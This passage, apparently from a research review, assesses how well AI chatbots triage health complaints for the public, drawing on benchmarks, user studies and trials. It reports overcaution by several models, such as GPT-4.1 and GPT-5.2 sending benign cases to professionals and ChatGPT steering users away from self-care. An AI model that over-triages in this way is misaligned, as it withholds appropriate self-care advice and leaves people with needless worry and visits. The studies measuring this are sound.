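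- Data-frame theory holds that people start with a rough explanation, or frame, and revise it when they notice details that don't fit. The second prompt told the model to question its first interpretation in this way.

Average accuracy across the ten models rose from 63.3% with the ordinary prompt to 67.6% with the first new prompt and 66.7% with the second. Nearly all of the gain came from self-care cases, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% with the first new prompt and 24.6% with the second. GPT-4.1 sent every case to a professional under the ordinary prompt but recognised 43.8% of self-care cases under the first new one, so it could evidently tell that some complaints were harmless.

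Despite the gain, GPT-4.1 failed to recognise an emergency in 4 of 20 attempts with the second prompt, having made no such mistakes before. Two emergency cases are too few to estimate the risk, but a less cautious prompt would be expected to cause this kind of error.

Neither prompt helped GPT-5.2. Kopka and Feufel suggest that its tendency to recommend professional care came with the new version and that prompting does not change it. They rule out the newer reasoning process as the only cause, because GPT-5.1 has it too and still improved with the prompts. Few ordinary users would write such a prompt, so any benefit would depend on a company building it into a product.

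### Models released after GPT-5.2

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, suggests that more recent models over-triage less. It covers 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Each model reads a summary of the kind a GP might have after asking about a patient's symptoms and history. It lists up to five diagnoses and may flag one as dangerous. The company checks whether the model flagged the patients who needed more than routine care and no others. The patients are synthetic, with 640 serious cases and 260 benign ones.

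GPT-5.2 missed 2.0% of the serious cases and raised a false alarm in 40.4% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra missed 2.2% and raised a false alarm in 27.3%. The other three models named above missed 1.9 to 2.2% and raised a false alarm in 27 to 29%. OpenAI's models seem to have become less over-cautious since GPT-5.2 without missing more of the serious cases overall. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11 of 25 cases of pancreatic cancer.

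The scoring may favour GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, because the first two wrote the reference judgments that the company used to check its answer key and the third helped to draft the rules. GPT-6.1 Sol had no such role and still raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The company also left out cases that could not be settled from the summary alone. In an audit, 27.0% of the models' answers to such cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept, so the models would probably miss more than 2% of serious cases among real patients.

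The benchmark's "benign" patients are also already in a GP's surgery, and the right answer is that the GP can deal with them there. So it doesn't test whether a chatbot would tell someone with a cold to stay at home, the kind of decision in which the Berlin researchers found the most errors.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often following a model's advice could seriously harm a patient, which accuracy figures don't show because they treat all mistakes alike. The researchers took 100 requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. An error counted as severe only if all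 three doctors who rated the action agreed.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

The 2026 revision of the study evaluates 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice.

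More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict about omissions and often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Press reports of the first version give different numbers. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, for example, reported 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases for GPT-5. Comparing that figure with the newer range doesn't show whether models have improved, because the first counts errors and the second is a share of cases.

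These percentages don't apply directly to the public, because the cases are doctors' requests to specialists. Such requests are already in medical language, include the facts the doctor thought relevant, and concern problems that a GP found puzzling. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that the specialists judged should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on the variants. Models from 2026 therefore still have some of the sensitivity to small changes in description seen in the Oxford trial, even when a professional wrote the description.

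### From a better answer to a better decision

In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues also asked 101 American generalist doctors to write treatment plans for the same cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some with conventional resources such as internet searches. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4, but not as well as leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's. This is the same uptake problem as in the Oxford trial, but among doctors using a much newer model.

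Better advice about what level of care to seek would remove one of the limits on the Oxford participants, but their gain would depend on how they used it. Suppose a newer model chose the right level of care 80% of the time. If its users scored 12 points lower than the model, as the Oxford participants did with theirs, 68% would choose correctly. If they mostly kept to their own view of the symptoms, the figure would stay near the control group's 43%. We can't tell which would happen from scores of the model's replies.

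A model could score higher while giving advice that is harder to use. HealthBench and NOHARM both reward completeness, so a model can gain points by mentioning another possible cause, test or precaution. A doctor can in principle sort through the extra suggestions, but the Oxford participants had trouble choosing between only about two.

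## Whether a chatbot can draw out what users leave out

The models in the Oxford trial did much worse at naming conditions when they had to rely on users' incomplete descriptions. Another model might still do well with what ordinary people type, since doctors start from incomplete descriptions too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. After doctors had read the referral letter and questioned the patient, their diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases. The letters must have helped, since another doctor had already organised the facts, but the result shows how much a good interviewer can recover.

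An incomplete first message is a problem only if the model can't draw out the missing details. Newer models ask more questions than older ones, but they often miss the most important one. Research on their questioning has mostly measured user satisfaction or used simulated patients, so it doesn't show whether better questions lead people to better decisions.

### How context-seeking works

Context-seeking means asking for missing facts before or while answering. It involves four steps, and a model can fail at any of them. For example, a user might report a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, much as one Oxford participant did.

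The model first has to identify what is missing. This message omits how the pain began, but a model will identify that as a gap only if it includes a brain haemorrhage among the possible causes.

It then has to choose the question that best separates the possible causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and that pain comes on suddenly in 80% of haemorrhages but only 5% of the other cases. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the other two columns.

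| | Before asking | If the pain came on suddenly | If it built up slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine or tension headache | 80% | 32% | 87% |
| Brain haemorrhage | 10% | 64% | 2% |
| Meningitis | 10% | 4% | 11% |

If stress is equally common in all three groups, asking about recent stress won't change any of the probabilities, even though the question sounds just as reasonable.

Information theory measures this difference as expected information gain, which is the entropy before asking a question minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability. The entropy of a set of possibilities is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each one. It is zero when one possibility is certain and high when several are about equally likely. Here, the question about onset lowers the entropy from 0.92 bits to an average of 0.71 bits, a gain of 0.21 bits, while the gain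 from the question about stress is zero.

However, this measure does not reflect how dangerous each possible diagnosis is. If the user says the pain was sudden, the entropy rises to 1.12 bits because migraine and haemorrhage are now both real possibilities, yet that answer means the user should go to hospital. A chatbot for the public should therefore favour questions that could change how urgently someone seeks care, even if other questions would narrow down the diagnosis faster.

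The third step is to ask in words the user understands. Few patients know the doctors' term "thunderclap headache," but a chatbot can get the same information by asking, "Did the pain come on all at once, or build up over hours?" Asking about one thing at a time also helps, because double questions are hard to answer briefly.

Finally, the model has to decide when to stop asking questions. If the pain was sudden, this user needs emergency care whatever else they say, and further questions only cause delay. If it built up slowly, meningitis is still possible, so the model should ask about fever and treat the stiff neck as urgent. The model can stop once no remaining answer would change its advice, which may be long before the diagnosis is clear.

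### Google's Wayfinding AI

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers describe the Wayfinding AI, a chatbot they built to ask for context in this way and tested on people with real health questions. They made it by further training and prompting an existing model, and refined it through three interview studies in the first half of 2025.

In the first study, ten people compared a version that answered immediately with one that asked at least four questions first. Eight preferred to answer the questions first, and all ten answered at least one.

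The second study, with 11 people, went less well. The chatbot now gave longer replies, with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants answered any of the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them as rhetorical. Participants said they valued the long replies, but they tended to skim them.

In the third study, which had 12 participants, the researchers always put the questions at the end. They also tried moving the answer into a separate column, so that only the questions appeared in the main conversation. Six participants preferred the two-column layout and four preferred a single column.

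The researchers then ran a blinded comparison, asking 130 Americans to discuss a health question of their own with both the two-column version of the Wayfinding AI and unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and for at least three minutes each. The figures below come from the 119 and 112 conversations that participants chose to share.

| | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First replies with no question | 4.2% | 90.1% |
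| First replies with a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| Average length of conversation | 4.5 turns | 3.7 turns |
| Average length when the user asked what was causing symptoms | 5.0 turns | 3.3 turns |

People supplied clarifying details far more often with the Wayfinding AI than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini, they were more likely to ask it to elaborate, change the subject or end the conversation earlier. This is good evidence that users leave out much of the information because nobody has asked for it, not because they can't provide it.

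Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI's helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its replies and how well it understood their goals. They also preferred it on all four when they compared the two chatbots directly. They were more satisfied with how efficiently it gave them useful information too, but in the direct comparison they had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use or which chatbot they would choose next time.

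The researchers measured participants' satisfaction but did not check whether they reached the right conclusion or sought the right care. The two chatbots differed in layout as well as behaviour, so participants may have preferred one partly for its two-column layout.

### Asking more often, but advising too soon

The Star reported OpenAI's six-fold increase in follow-up questions without giving a starting rate. Google's baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked them in around 10% of first replies. If the earlier version of ChatGPT asked about as rarely, current models would ask in around 60%. That would be a large step towards Andrew Bean's hope that chatbots will take some of the burden off users.

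A small test from July 2026 also suggests that current models often ask questions. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message with spelling mistakes and become more alarming as the patient reveals more. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so may be developing ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. In another, the patient thinks they have pulled a calf muscle, but may have a blood clot after a long car ride. The researchers gave the cases to OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 12 conversations.

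In 8 of the 12 first replies, the model asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, but in 9 it gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. All three models responded to the vomiting with home care advice, and none asked in that reply about chronic illness or regular medication. For the calf pain, all three suggested treatments for a muscle strain before asking about clots. They did better with a message that simply reported chest pain, to which all three responded with warnings and questions. The models were much less cautious when the user had already supplied a harmless explanation than when the first message sounded dangerous.

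The order of advice and questions matters because people may not read to the end. Hua and colleagues show a reply that GPT-5.5 Instant gave to the vomiting message in ChatGPT. The model first gives possible causes and advice on fluids and bland food, then lists warning signs, and only then asks four questions, one of which covers major medical conditions. A user who did what most people did in Google's second interview study would not answer the question about medical conditions.

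The researchers also tried a short instruction telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. With it, none of the 12 first replies offered self-care advice too soon. But asking first did not guarantee better questions. In a separate set of conversations, a simulated patient revealed facts only when the model asked for them. The patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The long car ride came up in all six conversations about calf pain.

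Once the patient mentioned skipping insulin, every model recognised the danger. As often happened in the Oxford trial, the models had the medical knowledge and lacked only a fact the patient had left out. The test shows that models from 2026 can still fail to draw out such a fact, but with four cases, each run once, it can't show how often this happens.

### Comparisons with doctors

*MedRoundsQA* compared models with doctors who interviewed the same simulated patients. The researchers turned 1,387 exam-style cases into structured records, then had an LLM play each patient and answer questions from the record. Three resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and five models each interviewed the patients in 60 difficult cases.

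On average, the residents reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%. The residents also needed fewer turns, about seven to the models' twelve. All three residents beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 19 of the 60 cases right. The other models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and two specialised medical models, HuatuoGPT and Llama3-UltraMedical. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models people use now.

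The residents did much better with the same patients, which is strong evidence that the patients' incomplete descriptions don't explain all of the models' failures. Some of the residents' advantage may have come from better diagnosis rather than better questions. They still missed half of these hard cases, so even good questioning doesn't recover everything patients leave out.

The researchers tested 15 models, a few of them from early 2026, on the full set of cases. Accuracy fell by 13 to 39 percentage points when a model had to interview the patient instead of reading the record. Kimi K2.5, the most accurate model in the interviews, fell from 72% to 42%, and GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%.

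Accuracy also depended on how the patient talked. The models were 7 to 8 points less accurate with patients who spoke as though they had little education than with the most educated patients, although the illnesses were identical. In one heart failure case, a patient who talked vaguely about eating too much salt led the model towards stomach complaints. When the patient instead mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked about breathlessness when lying flat and reached the right diagnosis.

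The best evidence on more recent models comes from *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 of them in simulated consultations. Each case had a checklist of what the model should ask about. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 61% of the checklist, Claude Opus 5.5 60%, GPT-6 Astra 59% and Gemini 3.8 46%. A newer model isn't always more thorough. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 57% and GPT-6 Sol only 41%, though the two may not hold the same place in OpenAI's range. The researchers didn't test doctors, so it's unclear what a good human score would be.

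All 20 models covered less with a private, hurried patient who knew little medicine than with an informed and forthcoming one, by an average of 7 points. They also obtained about 16 points less of the available patient information. So users' reticence still makes the newest models' consultations worse, but far from useless.

Deng and colleagues separately scored how well each model met the simulated patients' stated requests, such as for plain language or a focus on next steps. GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5% but covered only 41% of the checklist. A chatbot can therefore give people almost everything they ask for and still take a poor medical history. This is a reason not to treat the Wayfinding AI's good ratings as evidence that it obtained the right facts.

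OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant left out necessary questions less often than physicians did, which seems to conflict with the *MedRoundsQA* results. But those physicians were writing replies to existing conversations, and may have seen little point in asking a question that no patient would answer. The residents in *MedRoundsQA* had a patient to interview. GPT-5.5 Instant may also be better at asking necessary questions than the older models the residents were compared with.

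### Why more questions are not enough

In *MedRoundsQA*, the models that gathered the most information were not consistently the most accurate. Kimi K2.5 obtained only 14% of the facts in the patient's record but was the most accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 30% and was right in only 25% of cases. Longer interviews made the models' questions more relevant, but accuracy generally levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro asked clearly fewer questions than other models and may have settled on an answer too early, while some models asked several questions and still took a poor history.

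*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the steps separately, using problems in which the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing. It tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In logic puzzles, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. Even when told how many facts were missing, they often picked the wrong ones.

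Logic puzzles are very different from medical conversations, but the researchers also used diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines and textbooks, where one answer determines what to ask next. For pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact.

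Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether a model chose questions better than chance. They gave the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B part of a synthetic patient's record and a list of questions whose answers it had not seen. It diagnosed the patient correctly 43.8% of the time when it chose the question and 38.1% when the researchers picked one at random. With only 105 comparisons, that difference could easily be luck. A chatbot also has to think of its own questions, which is harder than choosing from a list.

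The models in this study also differed in when they stopped asking questions. They were given every available fact but were not told that there was nothing left to find out. Qwen still chose to ask another question in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two people with the same symptoms could therefore get an immediate answer from one chatbot and a long interview from another.

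### Training models to ask

Models can learn to ask better questions. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) made a benchmark called AskBench by removing essential facts from existing test questions. The model being tested can ask for the missing facts, and a second LLM plays the user, revealing only what the model asks about. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, obtained all the missing facts before answering in only about 12% of cases.

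The researchers then trained a small version of the open model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and adjusts itself towards those that score well. While facts were still missing, the scores were:

- −2 for giving an answer
- −0.8 for a question that sought none of the missing facts
- +0.8 for a question that sought some of them
- +1 for a question that sought all of them

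At the end, the model gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for a wrong answer and lost two if it was still asking questions.

After training, the model obtained all the missing facts in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more capable when questions are complete, scored 57%. Training can therefore correct at least part of a model's failure to ask. However, only a quarter of the test questions were medical.

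Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On another test, the original Qwen2.5 answered every clearly stated task directly, while the trained version did so only 62.5% of the time. A second version, trained to correct users' false claims, obtained all the missing facts even more often, in 81% of cases. But it was no more accurate than the first version, and it asked an unnecessary question in 14% of conversations, compared with 3% for the first.

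*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which leaves the model unchanged. Its system has an LLM list possible diagnoses with a probability for each and propose several questions. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities and repeats. Because it treats closely related diseases as partly the same, it favours questions that rule out whole groups of illnesses over those that distinguish similar ones, such as two types of pneumonia.

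In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest, caused by acute pancreatitis. When the LLM chose questions in the ordinary way, it kept asking about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had recently drunk alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis.

Across 469 cases with most of the information hidden, MedClarify was about 27 points more accurate than the same LLM answering without asking questions, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the LLM asking ordinary questions. Most of the gain, about 21 points, therefore came from asking any questions at all. The method also seems to help a stronger model less. On one of the three sets of cases, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points with Llama 3.3 and by 2.3 points with the newer GPT-5.1.

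Simply telling a model to ask questions is less reliable. Yang and Wu note that models given such an instruction became worse at diagnosis in an earlier benchmark, MediQ. Hua and colleagues' instruction improved the order of the conversation but did not reveal the diabetes.

### What real users know, and how long they will stay

Nearly all of these gains come from simulated patients, who are easier to interview than real ones. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients give clear yes-or-no answers, whereas real people may be unsure, contradict themselves or wander off the point. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients did far better than the human participants. Google's AMIE, a research system for taking medical histories, is one of the few systems that have interviewed people who are actually ill.

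Simulated patients can also supply facts that someone at home doesn't have. When Wong and colleagues hid one kind of information at a time, accuracy fell most without laboratory results (20 points) and scans (17 points). It fell by only 7 points without symptoms. MedClarify recovered much of the loss by asking for the missing results. A user at home with chest pain has no blood test to report, so a chatbot that needs one can only tell them to get it.

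Real users may also quit before the chatbot has asked enough questions. The MedClarify system asked about nine questions per case, and the residents in *MedRoundsQA* took about seven turns. In Google's study, conversations about symptoms averaged five turns, even with a chatbot that people liked. The studies may count turns differently, but a thorough interview probably takes longer than many users would stay. Google's participants had also agreed to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot, so their behaviour can't show how many people at home would quit a long interview.

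If many users do leave after one or two replies, the order of a chatbot's questions matters more than their number. The chatbot needs to ask the user with the stiff neck whether the symptoms began suddenly before it gives any advice about painkillers and a dark room.

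## Whether people decide better with a chatbot than with search or a symptom checker

Few researchers have measured the decisions people make after using a chatbot. Besides the Oxford trial, the most informative published study is a German one that compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom checker (an app that asks a structured series of questions and suggests possible causes or a level of care).

### Ada and ChatGPT in Berlin

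*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews and a randomised trial at Technische Universität Berlin. The researchers chose the symptom checker Ada because it was one of the best in earlier studies. In both the interviews and the trial, each participant judged one of 27 scenarios that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care.

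For the interviews, the researchers recruited 24 people, mostly friends, relatives and other contacts. Each person read a scenario, said what they would do, consulted Ada or ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and then decided again. With so few people, the interviews can show how users reason but not how common each kind of reasoning is.

People who felt sure of their first judgment saw little reason to consult anything. One thought a case of swelling was water retention and would have asked neither the internet nor an AI. Others accepted advice that fitted their own experience. When the advice contradicted what they believed, or listed too many possibilities, some stopped evaluating it and decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but was confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first.

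The trial followed in March 2024 and included 600 people in Germany with no professional medical training. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. They earned a six-cent bonus if their final answer was correct.

Participants did not use the tools themselves and saw only the results screen. The researchers gave ChatGPT the full scenario and asked how urgent it was. For Ada, three people independently entered the symptoms, and the researchers used the result most of them got. The trial therefore tested only what people do with advice once they have it, not how the tools get symptoms from users.

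| Correct choices | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Both the overall gain with Ada and the difference between the two tools were statistically significant. The percentages work out to 34 more correct answers after participants saw Ada's advice, 29 of them for harmless complaints that needed only self-care.

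Participants using ChatGPT gave about eight more correct answers in cases that needed a professional and about ten fewer in self-care cases, so their total barely changed. So ChatGPT mostly moved people towards more urgent care. If the three kinds of case had been equally common, the same percentages would have given ChatGPT users a gain of about five percentage points. But much of that gain would have come from emergencies, where each group had only about 22 participants and the improvement was not statistically significant.

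The ChatGPT result is now mainly of historical interest. Kopka and colleagues don't state which version they used, but they ran their trial two months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model was older than any in the Oxford trial.

### Why Ada's advice got through

One possible explanation is presentation. Ada recommends a level of care and gives a frequency for each possible cause, such as "4 out of 100 people". One interviewee saw that figure beside the fifth cause on the list and decided to go with the most likely one. ChatGPT answered in prose without such figures. One user complained that it didn't explain technical terms. Another complained that it opened with general advice to make an appointment, even though they had described their symptoms in detail. Some interviewees also trusted Ada more because it was an approved medical device.

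But opinions on presentation were mixed. One user trusted ChatGPT's direct, personal answers more than a page of search results, but interviewees criticised both tools for not explaining how they reached their recommendations. Ada also lists several possible causes, which weakens the contrast between one clear answer and many.

The content of the advice probably mattered more. The same research group's tests of later versions showed that ChatGPT rarely recommends self-care, so participants who followed its advice on a harmless complaint would usually have been wrong, however clearly ChatGPT presented it. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 scenarios (about 70%) in an earlier test, so following its advice would usually have helped. After seeing Ada's advice, 16% of participants switched to a less urgent level of care and 11% to a more urgent one, compared with only 4% and 13% with ChatGPT.

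In the trial, researchers answered Ada's structured questions, so the questions can't have made participants trust Ada more. The questions could have helped only by making Ada's advice more accurate. At home, a long questionnaire might produce better information or make people give up.

Kopka and colleagues also report that, among people who began with a wrong answer and then got correct advice, 37% switched to the right answer with Ada and 57% with ChatGPT. These percentages don't match the reported counts. The 37% is given as 63 of 170 people, but only about 141 people in the Ada group began with a wrong answer. The 57% is given as 38 of 52, which is 73%. So the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT was more persuasive than Ada when it was right, or which way of presenting advice works better. A direct test would give people the same recommendation in both formats.

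We also can't infer much about other symptom checkers from Ada's success. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, found that individual apps chose the right level of care between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. Laypeople's average accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 62.4% in the studies reviewed. Someone who always followed one of the worst apps would therefore do much worse than someone who used no tool.

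Symptomate, Infermedica's free triage website, offers a structured questionnaire and a conversation with an LLM. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares the two across 116,890 completed sessions from 2025. Users chose which version to use, so differences between the groups could reflect who prefers each one. The study recorded what users intended to do, which doesn't show whether they were right.

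### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Someone who already has the right answer can check a tool's advice against it. In the Berlin trial, 21 of 29 people who began with the right answer kept it after wrong advice from Ada, and 22 of 36 did so after wrong advice from ChatGPT. Someone with no idea what is wrong has to judge the advice without an answer of their own to compare it with.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The study used models that are now old, but its finding about readers doesn't depend on the models' quality.

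A more recent survey gives a more favorable picture of laypeople's judgment. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to rate ten accurate and five inaccurate pieces of chatbot advice on chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. On average, 75% of participants agreed that a piece of advice was accurate when it was, and 23% did when it was not. Participants also rated their trust about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong.

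People noticed many of the errors, but much more often for some complaints than others. About 77% rejected the wrong advice on heartburn, compared with 42% each for chest pain and the headache. More than a third thought the wrong headache advice was accurate. If people followed only the advice they believed, they would avoid most of the bad advice in this survey but also ignore about a quarter of the good advice.

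These figures should be treated as rough. Denecke and Gabarron judged which advice was accurate without asking a clinician to check. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later answers. Participants also reported what they thought and would do, but didn't have to act on it.

The survey seems to conflict with the Oxford trial, in which participants were apparently no better than chance at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions. But the tasks differ. Rejecting a whole piece of advice that contradicts common knowledge is easier than choosing between migraine and a brain haemorrhage when a chatbot has presented both as plausible. A newer model that makes fewer obvious mistakes could leave users with only the errors that are hard to spot.

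Warnings and tone don't seem to solve this problem. Survey participants generally found the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. The named source of advice has some influence. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered experiment, attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The attribution explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

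*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on how warnings about risk affect trust in LLMs compared with search. All participants read the same conversations, based on real Reddit posts about problems such as diabetes and arthritis, and then rated their trust and their confidence about relying on an LLM. This design isolates the effect of a warning on attitudes, but it doesn't show whether people decide better, because someone can trust chatbots more without changing their decision, or trust them less and miss good advice.

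### What counts as search

The University of Oxford called chatbots "no better than traditional methods", but search, the most common of those methods, can be hard to beat. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, Google raised students' accuracy from 63.6% to 76.2% across 470 answers. Medical students know which results to believe, so the public would probably gain less, but a chatbot that only matches search may still help people.

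Many search engines now also put an AI-written summary above the links, so a person who searches may read an LLM's answer and never open a website.

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) show in *Can You Tell Me?* how much such a summary can matter. They randomly assigned 261 people to three versions of a search page and gave each person one of three yes-or-no questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility (no), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (yes), or whether traction helps with low back pain (no). They took the correct answers, shown here in parentheses, from systematic reviews.

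One group saw only ordinary links. A second group also saw a summary by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer if a participant asked the question directly. The third group saw the same misleading summary and could also talk to a chatbot that taught them how to check sources but would not answer the medical question.

| | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
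|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and misleading summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, misleading summary and teaching chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The misleading summary lowered accuracy by about 23 points, to below the 50% expected from a coin toss. This shows that many people accept what they read in the summary, so an accurate one could raise a search group's score. Because the researchers made this summary wrong on purpose, the result doesn't show that real summaries make people worse off.

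Some of the harm may have come from people reading less. Across the three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to open a result, so this comparison can't prove that reading helped. Conversations with the teaching chatbot also took about three minutes on average, and several users were annoyed that it kept asking questions, including one who wrote, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

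Ordinary search results are also biased toward saying that a treatment works. About twice as many gave only a "yes" answer as gave only a "no", and 56% of people's first clicks went to a "yes" result, compared with fewer than 2% to a "no". Participants were right 89.4% of the time about melatonin, which works, but only 41.7% about antioxidants and 32.6% about traction, which don't. A chatbot therefore has much more room to improve on search when a treatment doesn't work than when it does.

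If a new trial finds no difference between a chatbot and a search engine with AI summaries, it may in effect have compared two LLMs. Researchers can switch the summaries off, which makes the comparison cleaner but less like what people now do at home, or they can record what participants saw.

### Why "no better" does not mean "equal"

Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users did "no better" than the control group, but this doesn't show that the two groups did equally well. A trial with too few participants can find no significant difference even when the groups really differ.

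A confidence interval helps to separate these possibilities. It gives a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For two separate groups of people who each give one answer, the interval is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

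where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people.

In the Oxford trial, the best chatbot group chose the right level of care 44.2% of the time, compared with about 43% for the control group. Each of the four groups had about 325 people. If each person gave one answer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 points worse with the chatbot to 9 points better. This calculation doesn't rule out a gain of several points, which would matter to a health service with millions of users. Some accounts of the trial suggest that participants gave more than one answer, which would make the interval narrower.

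For naming a relevant condition, the same calculation gives a range of 5 to 20 points worse with a chatbot than in the control group.

The Berlin trial's estimate for its version of ChatGPT is more precise because the trial recorded each person's choice before and after the advice. Only 50 of the 299 people changed the level of care they chose, which limits how much the overall result could vary by chance. The change in accuracy has a rough interval from 5 percentage points worse to 4 better. This is reasonably good evidence that the advice had little overall effect, but only for that mix of cases, because the overall result combines gains in serious cases with losses in harmless ones.

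The search experiment by Bink and colleagues shows that a null result can be misleading. The group with the teaching chatbot scored almost 14 points below the group with ordinary links. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance alone (the p-value) was 0.043, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers were testing four hypotheses and had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 to reduce the risk of a false alarm, so they didn't count the difference as significant.

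The researchers were right to apply the rule they had set in advance, but that doesn't show that the chatbot group's performance "matched baseline levels", as they wrote in their discussion. After adjusting for the question and for people's familiarity with the topic, they estimated that the odds of a correct answer with the teaching chatbot were 0.49 times the odds with ordinary links. An interval that fits their stricter threshold runs from about 0.2 to 1.2, so the data are compatible with a large harm, no effect or a small benefit.

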